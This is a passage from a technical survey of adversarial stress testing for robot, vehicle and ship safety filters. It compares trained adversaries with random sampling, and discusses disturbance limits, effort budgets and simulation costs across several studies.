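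Corso and colleagues tried a separate fix for each problem. To exclude collisions that were not the car's fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a dangerous distance and the proper response to it. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly in more than a set fraction of the steps. They trained one adversary with the original reward and one with the new rule, and sampled 1,000 sequences from each. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the original reward. With the new rule, it had behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the steps. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

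How well the rule works depends on its parameters, such as the assumed response time, which the experiment set to zero. A tester who knows the safety value function $V$ can avoid such rules by starting only from states with $V\ge0$.

To discourage repetition, Corso and colleagues paid more for a failure that differed from those already found. They divided each trajectory into $n$ segments and took the centre $c^i$ of each segment. The difference between two trajectories is then

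$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|c_1^i-c_2^i\big\|.$$

The reward for a failure was proportional to its average difference from earlier failures. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward function and returned 25 failures each time.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the difference term |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
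| Leading car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the added term, the search found two types of failure that the original search had missed, but a pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies to future work. The term also measures where the vehicles and people went, not why they collided, so two collisions with the same cause can count as very different if they happen at opposite ends of a crossing.

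### Recent uses

Adaptive stress testing has since spread beyond aircraft. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists applications to driving simulators, autonomous ferries and planners based on language models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the method to a commercial driving planner that rarely failed under Monte Carlo sampling. The results depended on the reward weights. One setting made the disturbances more probable but produced fewer failures, while a larger weight on distance produced more failures and more severe ones.

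*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) tests a safety filter in the strict sense, a collision-avoidance module that sits between a simulated ship's autopilot and its engine and rudder. The module passes on the autopilot's commands when it detects no threat. Otherwise it orders half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. It responds to only one threatening ship at a time, a weakness Sitorus and colleagues knew about in advance.

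The adversary steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each waypoint. It cannot observe the full state of the simulation, so its main version is a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. After 10 million training steps, it caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. The recurrent network averaged 66.8 per cent over five training runs, compared with 65.2 per cent for a similar network without memory, so memory made little difference. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

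The 68 per cent is hard to interpret. The study has no random-sampling baseline, so it is unclear how many of the collisions required a trained adversary. It also has no runs with the module switched off, so it is unclear how many collisions the module prevented. The 100 cases were the same ones used in training. The reward does not depend on whether the ship could have escaped, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

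The search also no longer targets the most probable failure, because a penalty for abrupt changes in the turning angle replaces the likelihood term in the reward. Another term rewards the adversary for heading towards an interception. The penalty smooths the ships' paths, but it is not based on data about how ships move, so the reward cannot rank the collisions by how likely they are at sea.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the module so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The same adversary caused only 19 collisions in 100 cases. After another 10 million training steps, with the two versions of the module chosen at random, the adversary caused 55. The new module had seemed safer mostly because the adversary had not trained against it. A tester who changes a filter therefore has to retrain the adversary before comparing failure rates.

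## Trained adversaries compared with random sampling

Training an adversary takes much more computing time than drawing disturbances at random, so it is worthwhile only if it finds failures that random draws would miss. Two studies of robots with safety filters compared guided and random methods directly. Nguyen and colleagues subjected four controllers for a simulated quadruped to trained attacks and to random pushes. Bao and colleagues compared a guided search with a random one on a simulated humanoid. The guided method caused more failures in both studies, but random sampling also found failures easily.

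### The quadruped stress test

The pushes are limited to 50 newtons, and the robot fails when any part other than a foot touches the ground. The safety margin turns negative slightly earlier, when a corner of the torso drops below 10 centimetres or a knee below 5.

Two of the four controllers have no filter. One is the task policy, a hand-written gait planner that makes the robot walk. The other is the fallback policy, a neural network that tries to bring the robot to a stable stance and, in this test, acts all the time. The remaining two controllers are filters that choose between these policies. The gameplay filter uses its simulated match to choose, and the critic filter compares the output of a learned safety critic with a threshold that Nguyen and colleagues tuned in simulation.

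Nguyen and colleagues trained one adversary against each controller, then tested every controller against all four adversaries, with 1,000 episodes per pairing and the same starting states throughout. They also ran two random baselines, one that draws pushes uniformly from the disturbance set and one that draws only extreme pushes, such as 50 newtons straight ahead. The table gives the safe rates, which are the same in the May 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 in the conference proceedings.

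| Controller | Fallback policy's adversary | Task policy's adversary | Gameplay filter's adversary | Critic filter's adversary | Uniform random pushes | Extreme random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Task policy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gameplay filter | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Critic filter | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

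With 1,000 episodes, the sampling error of each rate is at most about 3 percentage points either way, far smaller than the main difference found. A trained adversary adds most when a controller does well in random tests. With the gameplay filter, the robot fell in 16 per cent of episodes under uniform random pushes and in 11 per cent under extreme ones, but in 97 per cent under the filter's own adversary. For the task policy, a trained adversary could add little, because random pushes already toppled the robot in 97 per cent of episodes.

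Random pushes also do little to show which filter is better. The fallback policy and the two filters all score between 0.84 and 0.89, and the gameplay filter has the lowest of the three rates under uniform pushes and the highest under extreme ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gameplay filter is safer than the other three controllers. It has the highest rate in three of the six columns, in one of them by only 0.01. They also write that only the filter's own adversary can exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with the robot falling in 55 to 65 per cent of episodes against the other three adversaries.

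In another simulation, which varied the number of steps in the gameplay filter's lookahead, the reported safe rate was 100 per cent at every setting. The conditions must have been milder than in the stress test, where random pushes alone caused falls. The filter's safe rate was therefore 100, 84 or 3 per cent, depending on the test conditions.

### Attacks that the bespoke adversaries missed

A best response to a controller does at least as much damage to it as any other adversary. If training had always found the best response, each controller's safe rate would be lowest against its own adversary. This is true of the gameplay filter and, trivially, of the task policy, which never survived any of the four adversaries. The other two controllers did worse against the gameplay filter's adversary than against their own. The critic filter was safe in 44 per cent of episodes against its own adversary,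 which was the weakest of the four against it, and in 10 per cent against the gameplay filter's. For the fallback policy, the figures were 37 and 17 per cent.

A tester who had trained only the bespoke adversary would have estimated the critic filter's failure rate under attack at 56 per cent, although a stronger attack within the same limits raises it to at least 90 per cent. The tester would also have overstated the critic filter's advantage over the gameplay filter. Its failure rate is 41 percentage points lower when each filter faces its own adversary, but only 7 points lower when each faces the strongest attack against it.

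Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter's robustness made its adversary strong. This is plausible, because an adversary that can win with crude pushes gains little by refining them. But the critic filter looked about equally robust under random pushes, and its adversary learned much less. Luck in training could also explain the pattern, and one adversary per controller is too few to distinguish the two explanations.

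There is some evidence that an adversary can learn to repeat one kind of attack. While building their filter, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that in some runs the disturbance policy always pushed from the same side, which left the controller trained against it vulnerable to pushes from the other side. They fixed this by mirroring the recorded pushes and simulating them again. A test adversary that always pushed from one side would miss any weakness that only a push from the other side exposes.

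The training objective may also have contributed. In the method described, the disturbance policy learns to lower a value that depends both on whether the robot falls and on whether it reaches a stable stance. An adversary can therefore lower this value by keeping the robot moving without toppling it, but the safe rate counts only falls.

Whatever the cause, running every available adversary against every controller and keeping the lowest rate would partly fix the problem. This takes 1,000 more episodes per pairing and no further training. Repeating the training with other random seeds takes more computation but also shows how much the result depends on chance.

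The table also shows that testing several controllers against one shared adversary can overstate their safety. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 35 to 45 per cent of episodes against adversaries trained on other controllers, but in only 3 per cent against the adversary trained on it. Similarly, when Sitorus and colleagues changed their ship's avoidance module, the old adversary lost most of its effect.

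Oh and colleagues ran 50 trials of a quadruped under a learned disturbance policy. The robot was safe in 100 per cent of them with their learned control barrier function, in 38 per cent with a switching filter and in 16 per cent without a filter. The ranking is informative because all three controllers faced the same policy. The 100 per cent figure is less informative because the policy was general-purpose, not trained against that filter, and the filter used the same policy to predict the pushes. The same caution applies to *Winning a Won Game*, in which Oh and colleagues used this kind of general-purpose policy to test a jumping quadruped under forces of up to 30 newtons.

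The gameplay filter's row shows how much a correct prediction helps. In the filter's simulated match, Nguyen and colleagues use a disturbance policy that they trained against the frozen fallback policy, apparently the same adversary as in the first column of rates. Against that adversary, the filter's predictions should be exact. If the fallback policy can win from the starting state, the filter never approves an action that would lose, so the robot can fall only from states where the fallback policy would also have lost. The rates fit this, at 42 per cent for the filter and 37 per cent for the fallback policy alone.

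The filter's own adversary pushes in ways that the simulated match does not include. Against it, the robot was safe in 3 per cent of episodes with the filter and in 17 per cent with the fallback policy alone. The filter did worse because it approved task actions that it should have rejected. But most of its failures under this attack come from a fallback policy that cannot withstand the pushes, so even a perfect monitor could not have prevented them.

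### A search over goals for a humanoid

Bao and colleagues compared search methods on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, using scenarios from SPARK, a benchmark for humanoid safety filters. Each method picks one extra goal for the robot to reach before continuing its original task. A trial counts as a failure if the robot then fails the original task, which it completes when there is no extra goal.

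Their guided search uses the cross-entropy method, which Wang and colleagues also used for driving scenarios. The method is an optimiser rather than reinforcement learning, because it returns a list of goals and not a policy that reacts to the robot's state. It still belongs in this comparison because testers use both for the same purpose. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) lists the cross-entropy method beside learned adversaries and Bayesian optimisation as a way to produce failures for a controller to train on.

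Each method had 125 trials per scenario. Two variants began the search near the obstacles, on the hypothesis that the harmful goals would lie there.

| Method | Scenarios with a failure | Failures | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 40 of 40 | 1,760 | 35.2% |
| Random search, starting near obstacles | 40 of 40 | 1,751 | 35.0% |
| Cross-entropy method | 40 of 40 | 3,277 | 65.5% |
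| Cross-entropy method, starting near obstacles | 38 of 40 | 3,006 | 60.1% |

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text describes five scenarios for each of seven filters, or 35 in total, but the results table lists 40. The percentages match 40 scenarios, since 3,277 failures are 65.5 per cent of the 5,000 trials that 40 scenarios would give, but 74.9 per cent of the 4,375 that 35 would give. The abstract reports that the guided search found three times as many failures as the baseline, while the body reports 1.86 times as many. Only the lower figure can be right for these data, because random search caused a failure in just over a third of its trials, and even a method that succeeded in every trial would have found only 2.84 times as many.

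Both main methods found a failure in every scenario. At its average rate, random search needs about three trials to find its first failure. This takes about a minute and a half, since a search of 125 trials took 61 minutes on average. The guided search also draws its first batch at random, so it cannot improve on random search until it has results to learn from.

The cross-entropy method, a guided search, was the only method that missed any scenario. When it started near the obstacles, it found no failure in two of the 40 scenarios, while random search with the same start found failures in all 40. Unlike random search, the cross-entropy method concentrates on promising candidates, so it can settle in the wrong region, and 125 trials may be too few for it to get out again.

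A goal here is a point in space with three coordinates, so a grid with five points along each axis would use 125 trials. Random draws cover a space this small reasonably well. The quadruped's adversary chooses six numbers at every step, or 1,800 over three seconds. Nguyen and colleagues note that the chance of drawing the worst disturbance at random falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, which probably explains much of why random sampling did so much worse in their test.

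The selection of scenarios also favoured both methods. Bao and colleagues kept a scenario only if they already had a goal that consistently made the robot fail there, so the perfect scores do not measure how often a search would succeed in an arbitrary scenario. They acknowledge that they do not know how common such failures are and that many scenarios have none. This selection may also favour easy cases, since a harmful goal is easier to find when such goals fill a third of the space than when they fill a thousandth.

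Finally, the failure percentages appear to include runs in which the robot ran out of time without touching anything, so they are not collision rates. In those runs, the robot failed its task, but its safety filter may have worked as intended.

### Any failure, many failures or the worst case

The two studies measure different things, and "finding failures" can mean at least three.

**Finding any failure.** A developer who believes that a filter is exact needs only one counterexample. If a random trial fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent trials include at least one failure with probability

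$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At the humanoid's average rate of 0.352, ten trials give a 99 per cent chance of at least one failure. For the quadruped with the gameplay filter, where $p$ is 0.16 under uniform pushes, 27 trials give the same chance. By this standard, random sampling was enough in both studies, and training an adversary would have been a waste of time. Neither study measures the advantage of guided search when failures are rare, which is when a tester would most want it. The aircraft tests of Lee and colleagues come closer to this, since Monte Carlo sampling found no failures, though it was limited to the same 100 encounters.

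A larger collection of failures helps a developer who wants to see what they have in common or to retrain the controller on them. The guided humanoid search is clearly better at this, with 3,277 failures, 1.86 times as many as the 1,760 from random search. But the count treats every failure as equally useful. In one scenario that Bao and colleagues illustrate, the guided search concentrated on the region between two obstacles and found 21 harmful goals there. These may all have the same cause, in which case a single repair would remove them all. Random search spreads its trials over the whole space, so its smaller set of failures could well include more kinds of fault. Huck and colleagues sorted failures into types in the factory-vehicle test, but Bao and colleagues do not.

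**Estimating the worst case.** Let $F(\pi)$ be the probability that the controller fails when the disturbances follow policy $\pi$, averaged over the starting states. A designer who promises safety against every disturbance in $\mathcal D$ has to care about $\max_\pi F(\pi)$. Random testing estimates $F(\pi_{\text{rnd}})$ instead, and running more random episodes only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise. Testing with trained adversaries $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ gives a lower bound:

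$$\max_i F(\pi_i)\ \le\ \max_\pi F(\pi).$$

In the quadruped table, this bound is 0.83 for the fallback policy, 0.97 for the gameplay filter and 0.90 for the critic filter, up to sampling error. Under random pushes, the highest failure rates were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.14, respectively. The trained adversaries were therefore far more informative about the worst case, even though two of the four had not found the best attack.

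The humanoid study shows no such advantage for trained adversaries. If the simulation is deterministic, one harmful goal is enough to establish the worst case for a scenario, because repeating that goal makes the robot fail every time. Random search found such a goal in all 40 scenarios, so no method could do better.

### Stress tests without a search

Some filters fail so readily that a tester does not even need random search. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested one SPARK case with the same model of humanoid and made the conditions harder by hand. They added obstacles, put random noise on the distances that the filter receives, or delayed those distances by up to 10 simulation steps. Despite the title, they did not search for the worst disturbance. For five filters, the table shows how many simulation steps the robot spent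 in collision as the number of obstacles increased.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four of the five filters had no failures with 5 obstacles, but all five failed at least once with 15. This fits the high success rate of random search in the study by Bao and colleagues, who also used SPARK and tested three of these five designs. Failures are common in this benchmark once the conditions differ slightly from the standard ones.

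The best filter depends on the test, as it did for the quadruped. The control barrier function had the fewest collision steps with 15 obstacles, and the sliding-mode filter had the fewest with 30. The potential-field filter deteriorated most sharply under noise but had the fewest collisions when the distance data arrived late.

These rankings are not very reliable. Three of the filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the layout mattered as much as the number of obstacles. One long contact can add hundreds of steps, so a count of 258 may mean a single accident. Ghosh and colleagues explain that they used few random seeds because a full run often took several hours. They call the results for noise and delay preliminary. It is also unclear how many collisions were avoidable, because a crowded enough layout leaves the robot nowhere to go.

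Even so, any evaluation should start with a test like this. If 15 fixed obstacles already cause collisions under every filter, the developers need to fix those failures before testing with an adversary can reveal anything new.

### What makes a random baseline fair

An unfair baseline can make a trained adversary look better than it is. The quadruped study trains each adversary for a long time, then compares one episode from the trained adversary with one random episode from each starting state. It does not give random sampling any extra episodes to account for the simulation time used in training.

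A fairer test would spend that time on repeated random episodes from each starting state, and count the state as unsafe if any of them ends in a fall. For the gameplay filter, the result depends on how the 16 per cent of failures under uniform pushes came about. If every starting state carries the same 16 per cent risk, then 20 random episodes per state would find a fall from

$$1-0.84^{20}=0.97$$

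of the states, which equals the trained adversary's result. If instead the robot always falls from 16 per cent of the states and never from the rest, repetition would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 16 per cent. The truth probably lies somewhere between. The published rates do not settle it, but the simulation needed to find out is simple, and it would show how much of the gap between 16 and 97 per cent really required learning.

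Another missing baseline is a run without any pushes, which would help check the second possibility. Under random pushes, the robot fell at similar rates with the fallback policy and with each filter, as would be expected if no controller could prevent a fall from roughly a tenth of the starting states. A run without pushes would identify at least the states from which the robot falls by itself, and the tester could then remove them before making comparisons.

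Random pushes can also be weak because they keep changing. As So and colleagues point out, a bound on the disturbance at each moment allows an adversary to push at that bound persistently. A baseline that draws a new push at every step hardly ever does so. The quadruped simulation has steps of 10 milliseconds. A constant sideways push of 50 newtons delivers an impulse of 50 newton-seconds in one second. If a baseline draws 100 independent pushes in that second, uniformly from all forces up to 50 newtons, they largely cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) sideways impulse is then

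$$\sqrt{100}\times\frac{50}{\sqrt5}\times 0.01\ \approx\ 2.2\ \text{newton-seconds}.$$

Drawing only full-strength pushes along the three axes raises the typical impulse to 2.9, about a seventeenth of the constant push's impulse. If the baselines of Nguyen and colleagues drew a new push at every step, as random policies normally do, it is unsurprising that the extreme pushes did hardly more damage than the uniform ones. Holding each random push for a full second would make the typical impulse ten times larger within the same limit.

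Their tests on a physical robot suggest that persistence matters. In the preprint, they compared policies trained in different ways by pulling on a quadruped with a rope, and each pull lasted much longer than 10 milliseconds. A policy trained with random disturbances withstood at most 43, 46 and 57 newtons in three of the four pulling directions, and two of these figures are below the specification's 50-newton limit. The policy trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 newtons in every direction. However, these runs had no safety filter, a person applied the force by hand, and the two policies differed in more than their exposure to persistent pushes.

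A comparison ought to include simple attacks that fall between independent random pushes and a trained network. One applies a constant full-strength push from each of eight directions in turn and reports the worst result. This takes eight episodes per starting state and no training. The one-sided disturbance policies that Nguyen and colleagues saw in training were roughly like this, so a constant push might do much of what a trained adversary does. Another attack uses the cross-entropy method to choose the direction, timing and duration of a few pushes. If a simple attack brought the gameplay filter down to a safe rate of 3 per cent, the result would still show a weakness in the filter, but it would no longer be evidence for using reinforcement learning.

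The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Both methods should use the same disturbance limits and the same definition of failure. The driving tests that Giamattei and colleagues repeated show that this is easy to get wrong. If the aim is to find any failure at all, random sampling should also be free to draw new starting states, which is one of its natural advantages. Because a trained adversary depends on its random seeds, the comparison needs several training runs and should report the weakest as well as the strongest. For the critic filter, the safe rate was 0.44 with one adversary and 0.10 with another, a difference almost as large as the one between random pushes and the filter's own adversary.

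## How disturbance limits and simulation budgets shape the findings

The failures an adversary can find depend on how hard it is allowed to push and how many simulations it can run. Raising either limit produces more failures, but a stronger adversary may cause falls that no controller could prevent, while extra simulations only uncover failures that were already possible.

### When a push becomes too strong

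The pendulum shows where the line falls. Suppose it is at rest at 60 degrees, the edge of the failure set. As before, gravity contributes 8.66 there and full control takes away 10, while an outward force $F$ adds $F/4$. The controller can recover only if

$$8.66 + \frac{F}{4} < 10, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F < 5.36.$$

Recovery is possible at the force limit of 2 used so far, but above about 5.4 the pendulum falls whatever the filter does. This threshold depends on the angle, and is 7.3 for a pendulum at rest at 50 degrees and 20 for one standing upright. A tester who raises the limit from 2 to 8 therefore has to discard some starting states that were fair before, including rest at 50 degrees.

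A disturbance limit can also be too low to expose a fault. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest, leaning 27 degrees to the left, where the faulty filter commands only half the torque. Gravity pulls the pendulum outward with 4.54 and half torque pushes it back with 5, so a steady outward push must exceed 0.46 to move it farther left.

| Outward force | With the faulty filter | With full control | What a fall shows |
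|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.03 | Recovers | Recovers | |
| 1.03 to 2 | Falls | Recovers | The filter breaks its guarantee |
| 2 to 12.3 | Falls | Recovers | A better controller would have coped, but the guarantee does not cover this force |
| Above 12.3 | Falls | Falls | Nothing about the filter |

Failures in the third row can still help a developer who wants more robustness than the specification requires. They should appear separately in the results.

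### Per-step limits, total effort and penalties

A tester can restrict an adversary's strength in three ways, and each leads it to look for a different kind of attack.

A **per-step limit** caps the disturbance at every time step, $|d_t| \le d_{\max}$. Pushing hard at one step doesn't reduce how hard the adversary can push later, so it mostly has to learn which direction to push, and its best attack is often a full-strength push that lasts the whole episode.

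A **limit on total effort** caps the sum over the episode,

$$A_T = \sum_{t} \ell(d_t)\,\Delta t \ \le\ D,$$

where $\ell$ measures the effort of one disturbance. The adversary now has to decide when to spend its budget, and it looks for moments when a short blow does the most harm.

The two limits can give opposite results. Let $\ell(F)=|F|$ and start the pendulum upright and at rest. A blow with a total effort of 6.7 sets it moving at 3.35 radians per second, slightly faster than the 3.31 that full control can stop, so it falls. If the same effort is spread over 3.35 seconds as a steady force of 2, a competent controller holds the pendulum up throughout. But to deliver the blow within one control period of 20 milliseconds, the adversary needs a force of 335. Without a cap on the force at each step, an effort limit may allow forces that nothing in the surroundings could produce.

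The choice of $\ell$ matters as much as the size of the budget. With quadratic effort, $\ell(F)=\tfrac12F^2$, the total effort is 1,122 for the blow and only 6.7 for the steady push. A quadratic budget therefore favors an adversary that spreads its pushes.

A **penalty on effort** acts as an implicit limit. Suppose a failure earns a reward of 1 and each unit of effort subtracts $\lambda$. If $J(x)$ is the least effort that causes a failure from state $x$, the best attack earns $1-\lambda J(x)$, while doing nothing earns 0. The adversary therefore attacks only where $J(x) < 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it ignores every failure that takes more than 10 units of effort. Where it does attack, it looks for the failure that takes the least effort, whereas an adversary with a total limit of 10 units and no penalty earns the same reward whether its attack uses 3 units or 9.

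### Least-effort adversaries in LEAP-CBF

LEAP-CBF, the September 2026 method of So and colleagues, builds its filter around the quantity $J$. Training alternates between the least-effort adversary and the fallback policy. The fallback policy is trained without disturbances and learns to stay in states where the adversary would need the most effort to cause failure. One alternation was enough in all their experiments, and they then trained a final adversary against the finished fallback policy.

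If $J(x)\ge D$, the fallback policy survives every disturbance from $x$ whose total effort stays below $D$, because $J(x)$ is the least total effort that can make it fail from $x$. A switching filter can therefore let the task policy act while $J$ exceeds $D$ and hand over to the fallback policy when it does not.

In the simulated crowd task, filters designed for small per-step disturbances gave too little protection, and those designed for large ones restricted the robot too much. LEAP-CBF needed no per-step limit and achieved a better balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the finish line. In a simpler test, a vehicle on a line received short, strong pushes that exceeded the rival filters' assumed limits but stayed within LEAP-CBF's total budget. In the runs shown, only the rivals collided. This test favours LEAP-CBF by design, since only its assumptions held. Long, weak pushes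 could exhaust the total budget without exceeding a per-step limit, which would reverse the advantage.

The guarantee applies to the exact $J$, which a learned adversary tends to overestimate. $J$ is the minimum over all successful attacks, so if the adversary's best successful attack has a value of 6, the true minimum is 6 or less. A poorly trained adversary therefore makes the system look more robust than it is. The approximation that So and colleagues use carries no guarantee, as they acknowledge.

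A tester could train the same kind of adversary against a complete filtered controller and report the least effort that made it fail from each starting state. The tester would not have to choose a budget in advance, and the results would show how quickly failures appear as the budget grows, much as the sweep over disturbance bounds in *ISAACS* does for per-step limits.

### Limits calibrated from data

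The forces on a robot outdoors or in a kitchen rarely have a known bound. LUCID, a method from October 2026, derives the disturbance set from recordings. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies it to robots that plan with a learned world model, where uncertain factors, such as the amount of oil on a spatula, do not appear as variables.

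The adversary in LUCID changes the model's prediction of the next state. It may move the predicted distribution only up to a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A second check penalises predicted states unlike any in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set the limit using recorded trajectories that they kept out of training. For each trajectory, they find the largest divergence between the model's prediction and what then happened, and they choose a limit that covers 99 per cent of these values. They used 1,000 trajectories for a simulated car, so the limit there is roughly the tenth-largest value. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees a probability of at least 99 per cent that a new trajectory stays within the limit at every step, if it comes from the same conditions as the recordings.

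The car drives past an obstacle while a disturbance changes its velocity by up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction. Seo and Bajcsy knew the true equations, so they could check how well filters with different limits identified unsafe states.

| Limit on the divergence | Unsafe states missed | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated value | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated value | 6.6% | 2.3% |
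| Twice the calibrated value | 0.7% | 73.3% |

A factor of two in either direction spoils the result. A disturbance that reversed the steering at random had a milder effect but showed the same pattern. In a hardware test where a robot arm slid a fried egg onto a plate, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent with the calibrated filter.

Seo and Bajcsy also tried replacing the adversary with the worst of ten random predictions, but they argue that so few samples miss rare, harmful outcomes. The car results support this only partly, because the sampled version missed fewer unsafe states than LUCID (1.7 per cent) and lost accuracy by labelling too many safe states unsafe. The evidence is better in a simulated block-pouring task with more uncertain factors. With one of the task policies, the robot failed in 50 per cent of runs with the sampled version and 19 per cent with LUCID.

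Calibration could also give a test a defensible disturbance limit, but only for conditions like those in the recordings. The limit might not hold if someone later polished the floor, for example. If the calibrated set of disturbances is larger than the set the filter was designed for, a failure under disturbances found only in the calibrated set shows that the designer assumed too little disturbance, even if the filter works as intended.

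### How many random trials a failure takes

The strength limit also affects how many simulations a search needs. Suppose each random trial on the faulty pendulum at 27 degrees applies one constant force, drawn uniformly from the allowed range in both directions. About 24 per cent of trials end in a fall when the limit is 2, but only 3 per cent do when it is 1.1.

If a trial fails with probability $p$, the expected number of trials $N$ until the first failure follows from one step of reasoning. The tester always runs one trial and, with probability $1-p$, is back at the start:

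$$N = 1 + (1-p)\,N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac1p.$$

Finding a failure therefore takes about 4 trials on average at the first limit and 33 at the second. It takes about 6 for the quadruped's gameplay filter, which failed in 16 per cent of random trials.

Failures that depend on a sequence are much rarer. Suppose a robot falls only if six consecutive pushes all come from one particular direction, and each random push comes from that direction with probability one eighth. Then

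$$p = \left(\tfrac18\right)^6 = \frac{1}{262{,}144},$$

and random sampling needs about 262,000 trials on average. Even after that many, there is a 37 per cent chance of having found nothing, and a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 785,000.

This figure depends heavily on how the tester samples the pushes. A baseline that picks a random direction and holds it for six steps needs only eight trials on average. Learning has the advantage in this calculation only if no such simple rule can produce the harmful sequence, for instance because the direction has to change with the robot's gait.

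An adversary with the any-violation reward has the same difficulty. If each correct push visibly lowers the safety margin, a search can find the correct pushes one at a time, which takes eight tries per push, or 48 in all.

### When training pays for itself

Let $C$ be the number of episodes spent on training, and $q$ the probability that the trained adversary causes a failure in one episode. To collect $k$ failures, random sampling needs $k/p$ episodes on average and the adversary needs $C + k/q$. Training therefore pays off when

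$$k > \frac{C}{1/p - 1/q}.$$

An early driving study gives a realistic value for $C$. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained an adversary to steer a pedestrian into the path of a simulated car. Training converged after about 100 batches. The paper describes a batch both as 1,000 episodes of at most 50 steps and as 500,000 steps, which would take at least 10,000 such episodes. So training took either about 100,000 episodes or about a million.

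At $q = 0.97$, the rate at which the gameplay filter's own adversary caused falls, training for 100,000 episodes reduces the total number of episodes once the adversary finds its first six-push failure, and training for a million does so by the fourth. For a filter that fails in 16 per cent of random trials, the adversary saves only about five episodes per failure, so it would have to find some 19,000 failures to make up for 100,000 training episodes, which is more than any developer needs. Training may still be worthwhile for estimating the worst case.

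One way to lower $C$ is to share it between starting states. Koren and Kochenderfer trained one adversary on a continuous range of starting positions and speeds, and compared it with 32 adversaries each trained from a single starting state. The separate adversaries were still improving after 500 batches. The collisions the shared adversary found were more probable, but it caused a collision from only 25 of the 32 starting states, compared with 30 for the separate adversaries. It caused collisions in all 32 regions of starting states only when the tester sampled several starts in each region and kept the best result.

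Time limits also affect how testing methods compare. Giamattei and colleagues gave their learning agents and random testing four hours each, including training, and repeated every comparison 20 times. For roughly the first 50 minutes, while the agents were mostly exploring, all methods found collisions at a similar rate. On the straight route, the deep-learning agent then pulled ahead, matching random testing's total in less than half the time. An older type of agent, which stored its experience in a table indexed by exact measurements, never did better than random testing. It hardly ever met the same measurements twice, so it could not reuse what it had learned.

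### Episode length and random seeds

An episode can be too short for a failure to develop. In the escape-rate example, the filter with the lowest setting let the pendulum pass 60 degrees after 0.58 seconds, so a test that stopped at half a second would have missed this failure. Longer episodes also give random sampling more chances to find a failure. If the six harmful pushes can come at any point among 100, the expected number of trials drops from 262,000 to about 3,150. With a per-step limit, a longer episode also lets the adversary use more effort in total, so a higher failure rate over a longer horizon does not necessarily mean the filter is worse.

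For the same reason, a count of simulations is hard to interpret without their length. In the annual ARCH competition, researchers compare tools that search for inputs that break a system's requirements. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark simulations last from 10 seconds for a pacemaker to 100 seconds for a line of cars. The same budget of 1,500 simulations therefore covers ten times as much simulated time for the cars as for the pacemaker.

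The savings from a guided search can depend on whether they are measured in test environments or calls to the controller. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), one guided method needed 26 per cent fewer test environments than uniform sampling and 38 per cent fewer controller calls.

Training also depends on chance. If a training run produces a useful adversary with probability $s$, the expected simulation budget for getting one is $C/s$, so when one run in four succeeds, the expected budget is four times that of the successful run alone. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), competition entrants usually report how many of ten runs found a failure and the mean number of simulations. Ten runs are a small sample, since a method that succeeds only three times out of four still has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding in all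 ten.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Some filters require a lot of computation for every trial. With the gameplay filter's lookahead, a 300-step episode can require 90,000 simulated steps. Even a modest number of trials may exceed the simulation budget, so it makes sense to do most of the searching in a simpler simulator.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the backward algorithm, which learns from a single example.

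1. An adversary trains in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. The tester replays its disturbances in the expensive simulator and records the states along the way. The replay itself need not end in a failure.
3. A new adversary trains in the expensive simulator on episodes that start ten steps before the end of the recording.
4. Once it causes a failure, the starting point moves back four steps, and training continues until the episodes begin at the original start.
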